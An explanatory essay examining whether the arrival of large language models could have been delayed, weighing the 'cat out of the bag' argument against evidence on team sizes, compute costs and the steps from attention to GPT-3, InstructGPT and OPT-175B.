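# Could the arrival of large language models have been delayed?

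## What does the “cat out of the bag” argument claim?

Large language models are the software behind ChatGPT and the other chatbots that came into wide use after 2022. Each is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) that its developer has trained to predict text. The training uses so much data that the same network can then translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code. Many people who build these systems, invest in them or worry about them believe that the "cat is out of the bag", meaning that nobody can slow their development because the method is common knowledge and somebody will use it. This belief raises two questions: whether the models would have arrived at about the same time whatever any one group had done, and whether anyone could slow their successors today.

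### How developers make a large language model

Training starts with a network whose parameters, its adjustable values, are random. A program splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that does come next more probable. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the developer has a pretrained model and usually fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, more specific body of text. Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017.

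Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train a model. For an ordinary transformer, a rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is six because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so C is roughly 3.15 × 10²³. A single chip performing a hundred trillion operations per second would need about a century to do this. Compute is only a rough guide to how capable a model is, since a developer can waste it and better methods get more out of the same amount.

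Three systems come up often in this debate, all from OpenAI. The company announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. GPT-3 followed in the middle of 2020. It was more than a hundred times larger and could perform a new task after being given a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT was a descendant of GPT-3 fine-tuned for conversation, partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like those ranked highest. People in the field use "frontier" for the most capable models at a given date and for the research that produces them. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020 but is now far behind it.

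### The argument in steps

Most people who use the argument state it in a sentence or two. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, explained it at slightly more length in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website, a16z. “The AI cat is obviously already out of the bag,” he wrote. He argued that AI, unlike plutonium, consists of “math and code”, that anyone can learn to build it from free courses, books, papers and videos, and that more open-source implementations appear every day. He thought stopping it would take something like a world government that monitored every computer.

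Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, came to a similar conclusion in an essay that is mostly about the dangers of the technology. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), called the idea of stopping AI or even substantially slowing it “fundamentally untenable”. In his account the formula is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself once data and raw computation come together. “If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast.” And if every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, since nobody has a way to enforce a stop on them. (In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, so the January essay is no longer a full guide to his view.)

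Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. The knowledge that a developer needs is public.
2. Many actors can use it.
3. At least one of them will.
4. So restraint by any one of them changes little.

Andreessen mostly argues for the first two lines, and Amodei for the last two. But the conclusion also needs the premise that the next developer is close behind. Knowing that somebody will build a thing doesn't tell us when, and “changes little” is a claim about when. Amodei supplies this premise with his “nearly as fast”.

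Developers can be ranked by the date on which each would reach a given milestone, such as a model at GPT-3's level, with t₁ as the earliest date, t₂ as the next, and so on. If the first k developers all hold back, the milestone is delayed from t₁ to tₖ₊₁, or by tₖ₊₁ − t₁. Restraint therefore achieves almost nothing if the dates are weeks apart, but if they are years apart, the first developer alone can delay the milestone by years.

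These dates have to be inferred, because the historical record shows only a follower lag, the time between the first model at some level and the next developer's model at that level. Without the leader's results to learn from, the follower might have taken much longer. It might also have been faster than the lag suggests, because some teams change direction once a rival gets there first. Sometimes two groups reach the same result independently from the same earlier work, in which case the absence of either would hardly matter.

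The claim that at least one actor will go ahead depends heavily on how many actors there are. If, for illustration, each capable developer independently had a 90 percent chance of declining to build, the chance that all of them would decline is about 73 percent with three developers (0.9³) and about half of one percent with fifty. Real developers do not decide independently, because competition pushes each one to build when others do, and an agreement can restrain them. Still, three parties can reach and police an agreement far more easily than fifty.

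The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described this competitive pressure between countries in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). When one country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, he wrote, development continued elsewhere until the others could invade it or force it to reform. He saw one arrangement that would remove this pressure, a single highest authority for the whole world, which would have no outside competitors. That is roughly the world government that Andreessen considers too great a sacrifice.

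### What exactly is out of the bag?

“AI” is too broad a term for what gets out of the bag. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. For the question of delay, we only need to separate the method, the proof that it works, and the trained model.

The method is the network design, the training procedure and the many practical choices that go with them. It spreads through papers and shared code, and nobody can take back a published paper. But developers can stop publishing, and the public method then falls behind as they improve their own. OpenAI, for example, withheld the technical details of GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3. So the first premise may hold for the models of 2020 but only partly for today's frontier models.

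The proof that a method works gets out even when the developer publishes nothing, because a public demonstration is enough. Before GPT-3, building a network a hundred times larger than GPT-2 was an expensive gamble. Afterwards, other organisations knew that it had worked. A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch on the forum LessWrong, thought this was the decisive change. In the commenter's view, larger and better language models had been an interesting bet that most of the world ignored, but became an obvious thing to try once ChatGPT existed. The proof is also the hardest of these things to contain, because a company can keep its code secret but can hardly show the public a working chatbot without revealing that chatbots work.

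A trained model is a file. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running the model is harder than storing it, since the parameters alone would fill the memory of more than four of the leading AI chips of 2022, which had 80 gigabytes each. But anyone who has the file avoids the cost of training. If a developer lets anyone download the parameters, the model is called open-weight, and the developer cannot later recall the copies. OpenAI instead sold access to GPT-3 through an online service, which it could switch off.

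Andreessen conflates some of these. Elsewhere in his essay he points out that anyone can already use state-of-the-art AI for free through Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. That is true of the services of 2023, but people who used Bard did not get the model itself, which stayed on Google's machines, or the ability to build a better one. Even an open-weight model gives its holder roughly the level its developer had reached on the day of release. The metaphor fits existing models whose parameters have spread, but not models that nobody has trained yet.

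### Could not then, or cannot now?

Andreessen's “already” makes his sentence a claim about the present, and taken literally it implies that the cat was once in the bag. Amodei writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, and perhaps from when people first controlled fire. His claim is about the past, and it implies that nobody could have prevented these systems from arriving, whatever OpenAI or Google had chosen to do.

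The claim about the past and the claim about the present can each be true without the other. Perhaps a handful of people made an unusual bet around 2019 that others would not have made for years, and its success showed everyone what to do. In that case, delay was possible before the models arrived and became very hard afterwards. The reverse is also conceivable. Dozens of groups might have been able to build the early, comparatively cheap models, so that no one's restraint would have made a difference, while frontier models might since have become so expensive to build that a few companies and governments control their development. People who want a deliberate slowdown considered now, as the researcher Katja Grace does, need to reject only the claim about the present, not the one about the past.

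The claims about the past and the present need different evidence. The first depends on who had the money, staff and inclination to build large language models at the time, and the second on who can pay to build them today and whether anyone could make those developers stop.

Claims about the past also depend on which events one imagines not happening. In the discussion under Critch's post, one participant guessed that Google and others were only about six months from their own releases when OpenAI brought out its chatbots. The commenter mentioned earlier put the effect of OpenAI's work at 3 to 7 years. Both guesses could be right, because they can refer to different scenarios. Six months is the delay if OpenAI had its models but didn't launch them as products. The larger figure is the delay without OpenAI's earlier decisions to scale GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and to invest in RLHF, in which case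 its rivals might not have been trying to build chatbots. I suspect much of the disagreement about whether language models "would have happened anyway" arises because people have different scenarios in mind.

### The technological completion conjecture

Claims that AI is inevitable are instances of a broader idea that Bostrom has put forward in several publications, the technological completion conjecture. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* (2023) describes it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease.

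The conjecture would not apply if research stopped everywhere and for good, but one laboratory's decision to abstain comes nowhere near that. The conjecture therefore supports the view that language models, being physically possible, would have come sooner or later. It sets no date, however, and is consistent with a delay of five years or five centuries. Bostrom himself considers such long periods when he asks those who doubt that some future technology will ever arrive whether they mean not even in fifty years, in two hundred, or in ten thousand. One can accept the conjecture in full and still hold that GPT-3 could have arrived in 2026 instead of 2020. Amodei's remark about the transistor may well be right about whether the technology would arrive, but it also leaves the year open.

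An earlier statement by Bostrom, from 2002, is closer to the practical argument. He wrote that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is “probably impossible to prevent”, in a passage that Michael Nielsen discusses in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom reasoned that no ban could be fully enforced in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. For some technologies, such as self-replicating destructive nanobots, a single breach could end humanity.

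Nielsen finds this too dismissive. The locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, he writes, but they are still worth having. He also offers nuclear power as a plausible counterexample. Opposition did not stop it overall, but may have made certain kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them, even without a direct ban. One could reply that those kinds then lacked commercial potential, but Nielsen answers that public sentiment, among other things, can change a technology's commercial potential. He does not document the case, so it is limited as historical evidence. His point about locks seems to me stronger for present purposes, because even if a slower developer goes ahead anyway, the world loses only part of the delay.

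### Where cost comes in

Bostrom's 2002 claim makes an exception for technologies that rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Andreessen's contrast between AI and plutonium implies that AI falls outside this exception and so cannot be prevented. He is right about the code, but using it at GPT-3's scale requires a great many specialised chips, which are made in some of the most elaborate factories in existence.

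Nielsen's example is ASML, a Dutch company with a de facto monopoly on the advanced lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. The United States pressed it in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote. People in the semiconductor industry told him that ASML's advantage is surprisingly hard to replicate, and he thinks that doing so might take well over a decade. Amodei relies on the same bottleneck. Right after calling slowing down untenable, he proposes denying autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, which would hold them back for a few years and let democracies use some of that lead to build more carefully. He calls the result a “slight moderation”. Yet the proposal only makes sense if building powerful AI depends on something scarce that can be withheld, in this case computation. That fits poorly with the picture of a technology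 that emerges wherever there is data and computation.

The premise that many actors can use the public knowledge depends on how much frontier research costs. If it is cheap, thousands of actors can do it and the argument is strong. If it is expensive, few can, the gaps between the dates t₁, t₂ and t₃ are probably wider, and a government or a treaty has fewer parties to deal with. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research organisation, took the second view in 2023, arguing that large-scale models remained mostly under the control of the big technology companies because of the computing and data they require. Andreessen wrote the same year that AI would be everywhere, like air. He can be right about the knowledge and the use of finished products while the institute is right about who can train the largest models.

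High costs are only a limited help to someone who wants a delay, for two reasons. First, costs fall. Nielsen observes that tiny teams with modest means often outperform systems that took enormous teams and resources a few years earlier. A given level of ability therefore spreads beyond the few who first controlled it, even while the frontier stays expensive. Second, the actors who can pay tend to have the most to gain. Amodei speaks of trillions of dollars a year, and he regards the size of the prize as the main reason restraint is so hard. A few determined developers may be no easier to stop than many less committed ones.

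### Waiting for computing power or waiting for ideas

The disagreement about timing comes from two different views of what limits AI progress. The commenter under Critch's post deliberately simplified both and described them in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work, but both views apply equally to language models.

In a compute-constrained world, the date the technology arrives depends only on the price of computing, not on who is in the field. A developer who abstains does not delay that date, and one who spends heavily and early only makes some intermediate systems appear sooner. On this picture, the commenter considers OpenAI's work a benefit because it gave researchers GPT-3 and GPT-4 to study and gave the world a warning, without bringing that date forward. The only way to delay the technology would be to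 act on the price of computing, for instance by limiting chip production.

Holding back an intermediate system in such a world also creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that allows rapid catch-up once the delay ends. Another participant in the discussion worried that if ChatGPT's equivalent had come later, more cheap computing power would have been available and society would have had less time to respond.

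In an insight-constrained world, progress is a series of steps taken approximately in order, and the price of computing is irrelevant. Some steps are new ideas, such as the transformer, RLHF, or the discovery of how best to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. Others are decisions to try an old idea at greater scale, such as the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3. An actor who takes a step early brings forward everything that depends on it, while one who declines delays everything that depends on it until somebody else takes the step. A single organisation can therefore cause a real delay by holding back, and the length of the delay depends on how unusual that organisation was.

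The commenter called both pictures “fake”, because more computing can make up for a weaker method and vice versa, but thought the real world was closer to the insight-constrained one. Others in the thread were less sure that an early step does net harm. One argued that the hype and funding were bound to come once research reached a certain point, and that it was better for them to come early because that left more time to bring the technology under control.

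Even if computing matters most, there is still some room for delay, because someone has to pay for the computing. Suppose the price of computing halves every h years, the leading developer is willing to spend B₁ on a model, and the next is willing to spend only B₂. Without any new ideas, the second developer waits h × log₂(B₁/B₂) years until the same model fits its budget. In a hypothetical case where prices halve every two years and the second developer would pay a quarter as much, it waits four years. The formula shows why the original cost matters whether computing or insight is more important. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 consisted largely of buying more computation, but the commenter classifies it as insight because someone had to decide to pay before anyone knew it would work.

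## How many people and how much computing did it take to create large language models?

Each step needed few people. The first step, in 2014, took three researchers and a single graphics processing unit (GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel). In 2020, about 25 people built GPT-3 in roughly three months. The amount of computing grew much faster than the teams did. Training GPT-3 took nearly 14,000 times as many operations as training the largest of the original transformers in 2017.

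### Attention and the transformer

The work began in machine translation. The neural translation systems of 2014 used one network to compress a sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length, and a second network to write the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the list was too small for long sentences. Their remedy, now called attention, lets the second network look back at the whole source sentence. For each word i of the translation, the network scores every source word j, converts the scores into weights α that add up to one, and uses the weighted average

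cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

where hⱼ is the list of numbers that represents source word j in its context. The network learns the scoring from examples, along with everything else.

On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, from 17.82 to 26.75. A version trained for longer reached 28.45, still below the 33.30 that Moses, a conventional translation system, scored on the same sentences. The first version took 111 hours to train on one GPU, and the second took 252. The team thanked the developers of Theano, a free software library, and the Canadian public bodies that gave them money and computing time. They also acknowledged that Alex Graves had used a similar but more restricted mechanism to generate handwriting a year earlier.

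Attention was still an addition to a recurrent network, which reads words one after another and so needs n sequential steps for n words, however many chips it runs on. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In the paper's transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares each token's query with every token's key, and the better a key matches, the more it uses the value of the token that key belongs to. During training, it can do this for all positions at once. The number of comparisons grows with n², but GPUs can do them efficiently as large matrix multiplications. This made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text.

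*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) had eight authors, nearly all at Google. Training the larger of its two models took three and a half days on eight GPUs, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That model beat the best earlier results on English-to-German translation by more than two BLEU points. Each GPU sold for $5,699 at release (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, 2024), so eight would have cost about $46,000.

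### Pretraining on raw text

In 2018, four groups showed that a network could learn a lot about language from unlabelled text and then use what it had learned for other tasks. Until then, developers had mostly trained a new system for each task on examples that people had labelled with the right answers.

Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder came first, in January, with ULMFiT. They trained a language model on Wikipedia and fine-tuned it to classify texts. Within weeks, seven researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed with ELMo, which fed the internal representations of a pretrained language model into other systems. Both models were recurrent. In June, four researchers at OpenAI pretrained a transformer, GPT-1, on several thousand books and fine-tuned it for a range of tasks. It had 12 layers, according to the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023),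 and OpenAI trained it on eight GPUs for a month. In October, four researchers at Google introduced BERT, which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Training the larger version took four days on 64 of Google's own AI chips. BERT's success set off what the textbook calls a "gold rush" in which researchers built ever larger language models.

GPT-2 (2019) kept GPT-1's design but was more than ten times the size. Its six authors trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, GPT-2 could attempt several tasks with no change to its parameters, which added evidence that fine-tuning might be unnecessary. It could translate, summarise and answer questions by continuing a text, though the results were often poor.

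The GPT-2 paper does not give the training compute. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight collected four estimates:

- The 6ND rule gives 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations for a single pass through the data. This is too low, because OpenAI made several passes.
- An unsourced account of the hardware implies about 8 × 10²⁰.
- DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, used about 2.5 × 10²¹ to train a model of the same size on a dataset 14 times larger.
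- A published survey by Sevilla and colleagues also has 2.5 × 10²¹, for GPT-2 itself.

OpenAI's later description of GPT-2 supports the upper part of this range. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives the computing used to train a model of GPT-2's size as "tens of petaflop/s-days". One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so even ten of them come to almost 9 × 10²⁰.

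### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020, ten OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many small models and measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. When they used training compute C efficiently, the loss L fell along a smooth curve, approximately

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. An improvement of 11 percent sounds small, but the regularity was what mattered. A developer could fit the curve to cheap models and forecast the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. The curve could not say which new abilities a lower loss would bring.

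The scaling laws also changed how OpenAI used its computing. They implied that a developer with a fixed amount of computing should train a much larger model on fewer tokens than was usual. For example, a GPT-3 variant with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much computing to train as RoBERTa-Large, a refinement of BERT with 355 million parameters.

GPT-3 was a test of the forecast. It used GPT-2's design, except that some layers attended to only part of the text, and it had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model that used all its parameters for every token. The loss followed the predicted curve over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight deviation. The new result was GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples, known as few-shot learning. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 reached 86.4 percent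 accuracy after seeing examples, compared with the previous best of 68 percent. Shortly before, other researchers had concluded from small gains on the same test that increasing hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors and describes their contributions. Seven people wrote the large-scale models and the software that spread them over many chips. Two collected and filtered the training text, and six tuned OpenAI's clusters so that the largest models would run efficiently. Others measured bias, ran experiments with human readers or studied how people might misuse the model. All ten people who wrote the scaling laws paper were among the 31, so largely the same team forecast the gains from larger models and tested that forecast.

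### Human feedback and ChatGPT

GPT-3 continued texts rather than answering requests, so it might follow a question with more questions. OpenAI addressed this with RLHF in InstructGPT (early 2022), whose paper has 20 authors. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

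Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. They also required a new kind of human labour, from about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same method later in 2022, with somewhat different data.

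### The steps side by side

Most of the figures for people, time and computing in this table come from the original papers. The papers up to GPT-3 give no dollar costs, so the costs are later estimates. The last row is OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3 that Meta released in May 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes it along with a family of smaller models.

| Step | People | Time | Hardware or training compute | Cost |
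|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (2014) | 3 authors | 111 to 252 hours per run | 1 GPU | – |
| Transformer, larger model (2017) | 8 authors | 3.5-day run | 8 GPUs, 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about $46,000 to buy the GPUs |
| ULMFiT (2018) | 2 authors | – | – | – |
| ELMo (2018) | 7 authors | – | – | – |
| GPT-1 (2018) | 4 authors | 1-month run | 8 GPUs | – |
| BERT-Large (2018) | 4 authors | 4-day run | 64 chips, 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | – |
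| GPT-2 (2019) | 6 authors | – | 2 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | – |
| Scaling laws (2020) | 10 authors | – | many small models | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 31 authors, core team of 25 | 92-day project | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | $12M final run, $49M in all |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 20 authors, about 40 contractors | – | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP on top of GPT-3 | – |
| OPT-175B (2022) | core team of 11 | 78-day project | 992 GPUs | $1.7M final run, $6M in all |

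GPT-3 came about a year after GPT-2 and took between about 125 and 1,650 times as much computing, depending on which estimate is used for GPT-2. Its team was about five times as large.

### What GPT-3 and its copy cost

The most detailed comparison of GPT-3 and OPT-175B is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), by Ben Cottier, who later led the 2024 study of training costs. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $33 million, and that all the computing, including trial and error and preliminary experiments, cost $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). For OPT-175B, he estimated $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) for the final run and $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) in total. He counted a core team of 25 people over 92 days for GPT-3 and 11 people over 78 days for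 OPT-175B, measured from the start of the project to the finished model. He left out people who worked only on matters such as bias and social impact.

These figures are careful guesses. Cottier warns on the cover sheet of the database behind them that the data are incomplete and that his sources are not always the most reliable available. Meta published the log its engineers kept while training OPT, which allows a partial check. The log gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, which is within his interval.

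The estimate for GPT-3 is much less certain. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of its whole development at only about $4 million, roughly a twelfth of the earlier estimate. Much of the difference comes from accounting methods. The later figure includes only the value that the chips lose while the project uses them, whereas the earlier one starts from cloud rental prices and applies a discount. In the 2024 study, using rental prices made final-run costs about twice as high on average. The later study also assumed fewer experiments. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a twelvefold gap, so it is safer to say that GPT-3's computing cost between a few million and several tens of millions of dollars.

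The lower figure also doesn't show how much hardware somebody had to own. GPT-3 was trained on Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. If each chip averaged a quarter of that, the final training run would have needed about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a month on some 3,900 chips. At the 2018 price of $11,458 each, the chips would have cost about $44 million, or around $92 million with servers and networking at the mark-ups Cottier and colleagues use. An organisation could avoid most of that bill if it had a partner like Microsoft, but otherwise it had to buy the machines or rent them at market prices.

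Staff cost much less than this hardware. Rethink Priorities put the labour for an average GPT-3-like project at $1.7 million ($380,000 to $3.9 million) and computing at about 16 times that. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost roughly $660,000. In the 2024 study, staff make up a larger share, 29 to 49 percent of the total for the four models examined. Applying those shares to GPT-3's $4 million of hardware gives roughly $2 million to $4 million for staff. This is roughly in line with Rethink Priorities' estimate, but the two studies disagree about the cost of computing.

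### Why the final run is only part of the bill

Developers can't try out their choices at full size, so they test them on small models first and hope that the results carry over. These choices include how fast the parameters should change, how much text to process at once, how to filter the data and how to divide the network among thousands of chips. OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to check that the loss followed the predicted curve. Training the seven smaller models took 14 percent as much compute as training the largest. Failed runs and discarded ideas also use compute, but papers rarely report them.

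Fixing a mistake in the final training run can be so expensive that developers may leave it in. The GPT-3 team meant to remove passages from the training text that also appeared in the tests they would use later. A bug left some of them in, and by the time the team found it, retraining would have cost too much. They measured how the remaining passages affected the test results and dropped several tests.

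Other projects give better evidence of how much computing a model takes in total, compared with its final training run. Meta's OPT team estimated its total at about twice the final run. For BLOOM, a model of similar size that an international collaboration trained in 2022, the final run used 37 percent of the project's energy, so the total was about 2.7 times as much. From such evidence, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the total is 1.2 to 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2. Cottier's earlier dollar figures imply a ratio of about four for GPT-3, the top of that range. A researcher at an industrial laboratory had told him that experienced developers would spend at least as much on preliminary work as on the final run, and that a team learning from scratch might spend ten times as much.

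### Why repeating is cheaper than inventing

A team that copies a published model already knows that the design works, while the inventor has to pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful one. If each attempt costs c and one in ten succeeds, inventing the model costs 10c on average and copying it costs c. The GPT-3 paper showed other teams that a model of GPT-3's size was worth having, and it gave the number of layers, the width of each layer, the batch size and the learning rate for all eight of its models.

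It is harder to tell from the costs how much this saved Meta. OPT's final run cost one-seventh as much as GPT-3's, but much of the difference came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. The total costs don't show whether Meta needed fewer experiments, because Cottier applied the same assumption about experiments to both projects.

The staff figures are a better guide. On Cottier's numbers:

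- GPT-3: 25 people × 92 days = 2,300 person-days, or about 6.3 researcher-years.
- OPT-175B: 11 people × 78 days = 858 person-days, or about 2.4 researcher-years.

OPT, the copy, therefore took a little over a third of the labour. Both figures assume that everyone worked on the project full time, which is unlikely. The 2024 study assumes that each contributor spent between 5 and 80 percent of full time on it, with a median of 20 percent. At the median, GPT-3 would have taken about 1.3 researcher-years and OPT about 0.5. Other errors make the estimates too low. For example, the 25 people counted for GPT-3 don't include the 16 non-authors thanked by name in its paper, or OpenAI's infrastructure and supercomputing teams, which are thanked in their entirety.

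The comparison also leaves out most of the earlier work that Meta could use for free. The 6.3 researcher-years counted for GPT-3 exclude the work on GPT-1, GPT-2, the scaling laws and the transformer. By 2022 there was also free software for training very large models, which Rethink Priorities ranks among the main reasons later projects went faster. Cottier still thought a core team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more. With about $10 million for computing, a team of four with that experience might have been able to reproduce GPT-3 by May 2022. With $2 million, the team would have had to be as skilled and well equipped as the top few laboratories.

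### From a few dozen researcher-years to many thousands

Adding up the whole sequence gives very different totals depending on who counts as having contributed.

The low count includes only the core teams of the key papers. The ten papers from attention to InstructGPT have 95 authorships, which is about 75 different people because some researchers worked on several papers. If each authorship represents three months to a year of full-time work, the total is about 25 to 95 researcher-years. Three months is roughly how long the GPT-3 project lasted, and a year leaves room for earlier experiments that the papers don't mention. If researchers spent only 20 percent of their time on the work, the lower figure falls to about five researcher-years.

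The high count adds everything those teams relied on, including the failures. Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with several rival designs that are now mostly of historical interest. The three that used the most computing each combined the predictions of several models. Together they took about 3 × 10²¹ operations on English-to-French translation, more than 100 times what the larger transformer needed. The GPT-3 paper lists many other directions, including networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, networks that vary how long they compute, and methods for making models smaller. It describes the recent innovation in language models as enormous and notes that GPT-3 leaves most of it out.

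Large language models also depended on software libraries, chips, supercomputers and decades of earlier research on neural networks. One participant in a discussion recorded in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared GPT-3 to a large particle accelerator experiment, which needs people with many different skills to run the equipment as well as to design the study. The GPT-3 team also thanks the millions of people who wrote the text used to train the model. Nobody has a reliable total for all this work. For illustration, 2,000 people working on neural networks for language, and on the tools for them, from 2014 to 2020 would make 12,000 researcher-years. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

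The two counts are so far apart because the low one includes only work that turned out to matter, and only the people who worked on it last. It leaves out the effort that went into Theano, the V100 and every failed alternative. That is reasonable for someone who already has the results, but nobody in 2014 could have picked out the ten papers and funded only those. dynomight makes a similar point by contrasting language models with the moon landing. The United States knew in 1961 what it had to build to reach the moon, but nobody had such a plan for language models. Cheaper computing made more experiments possible, and promising results attracted people and money, which led to more experiments.

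Most of the high count is irrelevant to the question of delay, because nearly all of that work was finished and public by early 2019 and would have stayed public if OpenAI had closed. The relevant figure is the labour and money still needed to turn the published knowledge into the next model. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 6.3 researcher-years for GPT-3 itself, perhaps 2.5 more for the scaling laws (ten people for three months), and computing that cost between a few million and several tens of millions of dollars.

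A step that took few researcher-years was not necessarily easy to delay, because the few people who would have had to hold back could have been replaced by just as few others. Suppose n equally capable teams are looking for the same idea, and the first to find it takes a year on average. If one team gives up, the average wait becomes n/(n − 1) years, which is about 19 days longer with 20 teams and a year longer with two.

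Four groups published versions of pretraining between January and October 2018. Two of them used recurrent networks, so pretraining did not depend on the transformer. The absence of any one group would probably have made little difference. The move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 looks more dependent on a single group, since the same small team made the forecast and tested it, using a partner's supercomputer and spending more than any university team would normally pay.

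## Did ideas or computing power decide when they arrived?

Enough hardware to train a large language model existed more than a decade before GPT-2, so the price of computing alone did not determine when these models arrived. The hardware was of little use without the transformer, which researchers found through experiments that had only recently become cheap.

### Could a 2005 supercomputer have trained GPT-2?

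BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the most powerful computer in the world from 2004 to 2008. By November 2005 it could perform about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. dynomight divided GPT-2's training compute by this speed, taking 10²¹ operations as a round figure within the range of the four estimates:

10²¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 3.6 million seconds

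That is about 41 days, on a machine that was running 13 years before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

The speed comes from a benchmark, and real programs run slower. TOP500 (2006), the ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists BlueGene/L at 280.6 trillion operations per second on Linpack, a test that solves a very large system of linear equations. NNSA (2006), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, announced a record for a scientific application, 207.3 trillion operations per second on a simulation of metals under pressure. At that speed, training GPT-2 would take 56 days. A particle-physics program on the same machine ran at only about 70 trillion, and at that speed training would take more than five months. The uncertainty about GPT-2's training compute matters more than the choice of speed. At the speed of the metals simulation, the four estimates of that compute give training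 times from 11 to 140 days.

BlueGene/L had enough memory to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though using it would have been awkward. *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) describes 65,536 nodes with 512 megabytes each, or 32 terabytes in all. Training the model with today's usual method would take about 24 gigabytes, at about 16 bytes per parameter (for the parameter, its latest correction and two running averages). No single node could hold that, so a team would have had to spread each copy of the model over some 64 nodes, run about a thousand copies on different pieces of text, and add up their corrections after every step. BlueGene/L had a separate network for adding up numbers across nodes.

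The software would have taken substantial work. The machine had standard compilers and the usual library for passing messages between nodes, but nobody had written anything like Theano for it. The metals simulation set its record largely because of new mathematical libraries from IBM. A language team would have needed similar help, which supercomputer projects get when their sponsor thinks the result is worth it.

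One of dynomight's readers doubted that there was enough training text in 2005. OpenAI collected GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text, about eight million documents, from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Reddit only opened in 2005. There was probably enough text, since search engines already indexed billions of pages, but it is less certain that there was an easy way to pick out the well-written ones.

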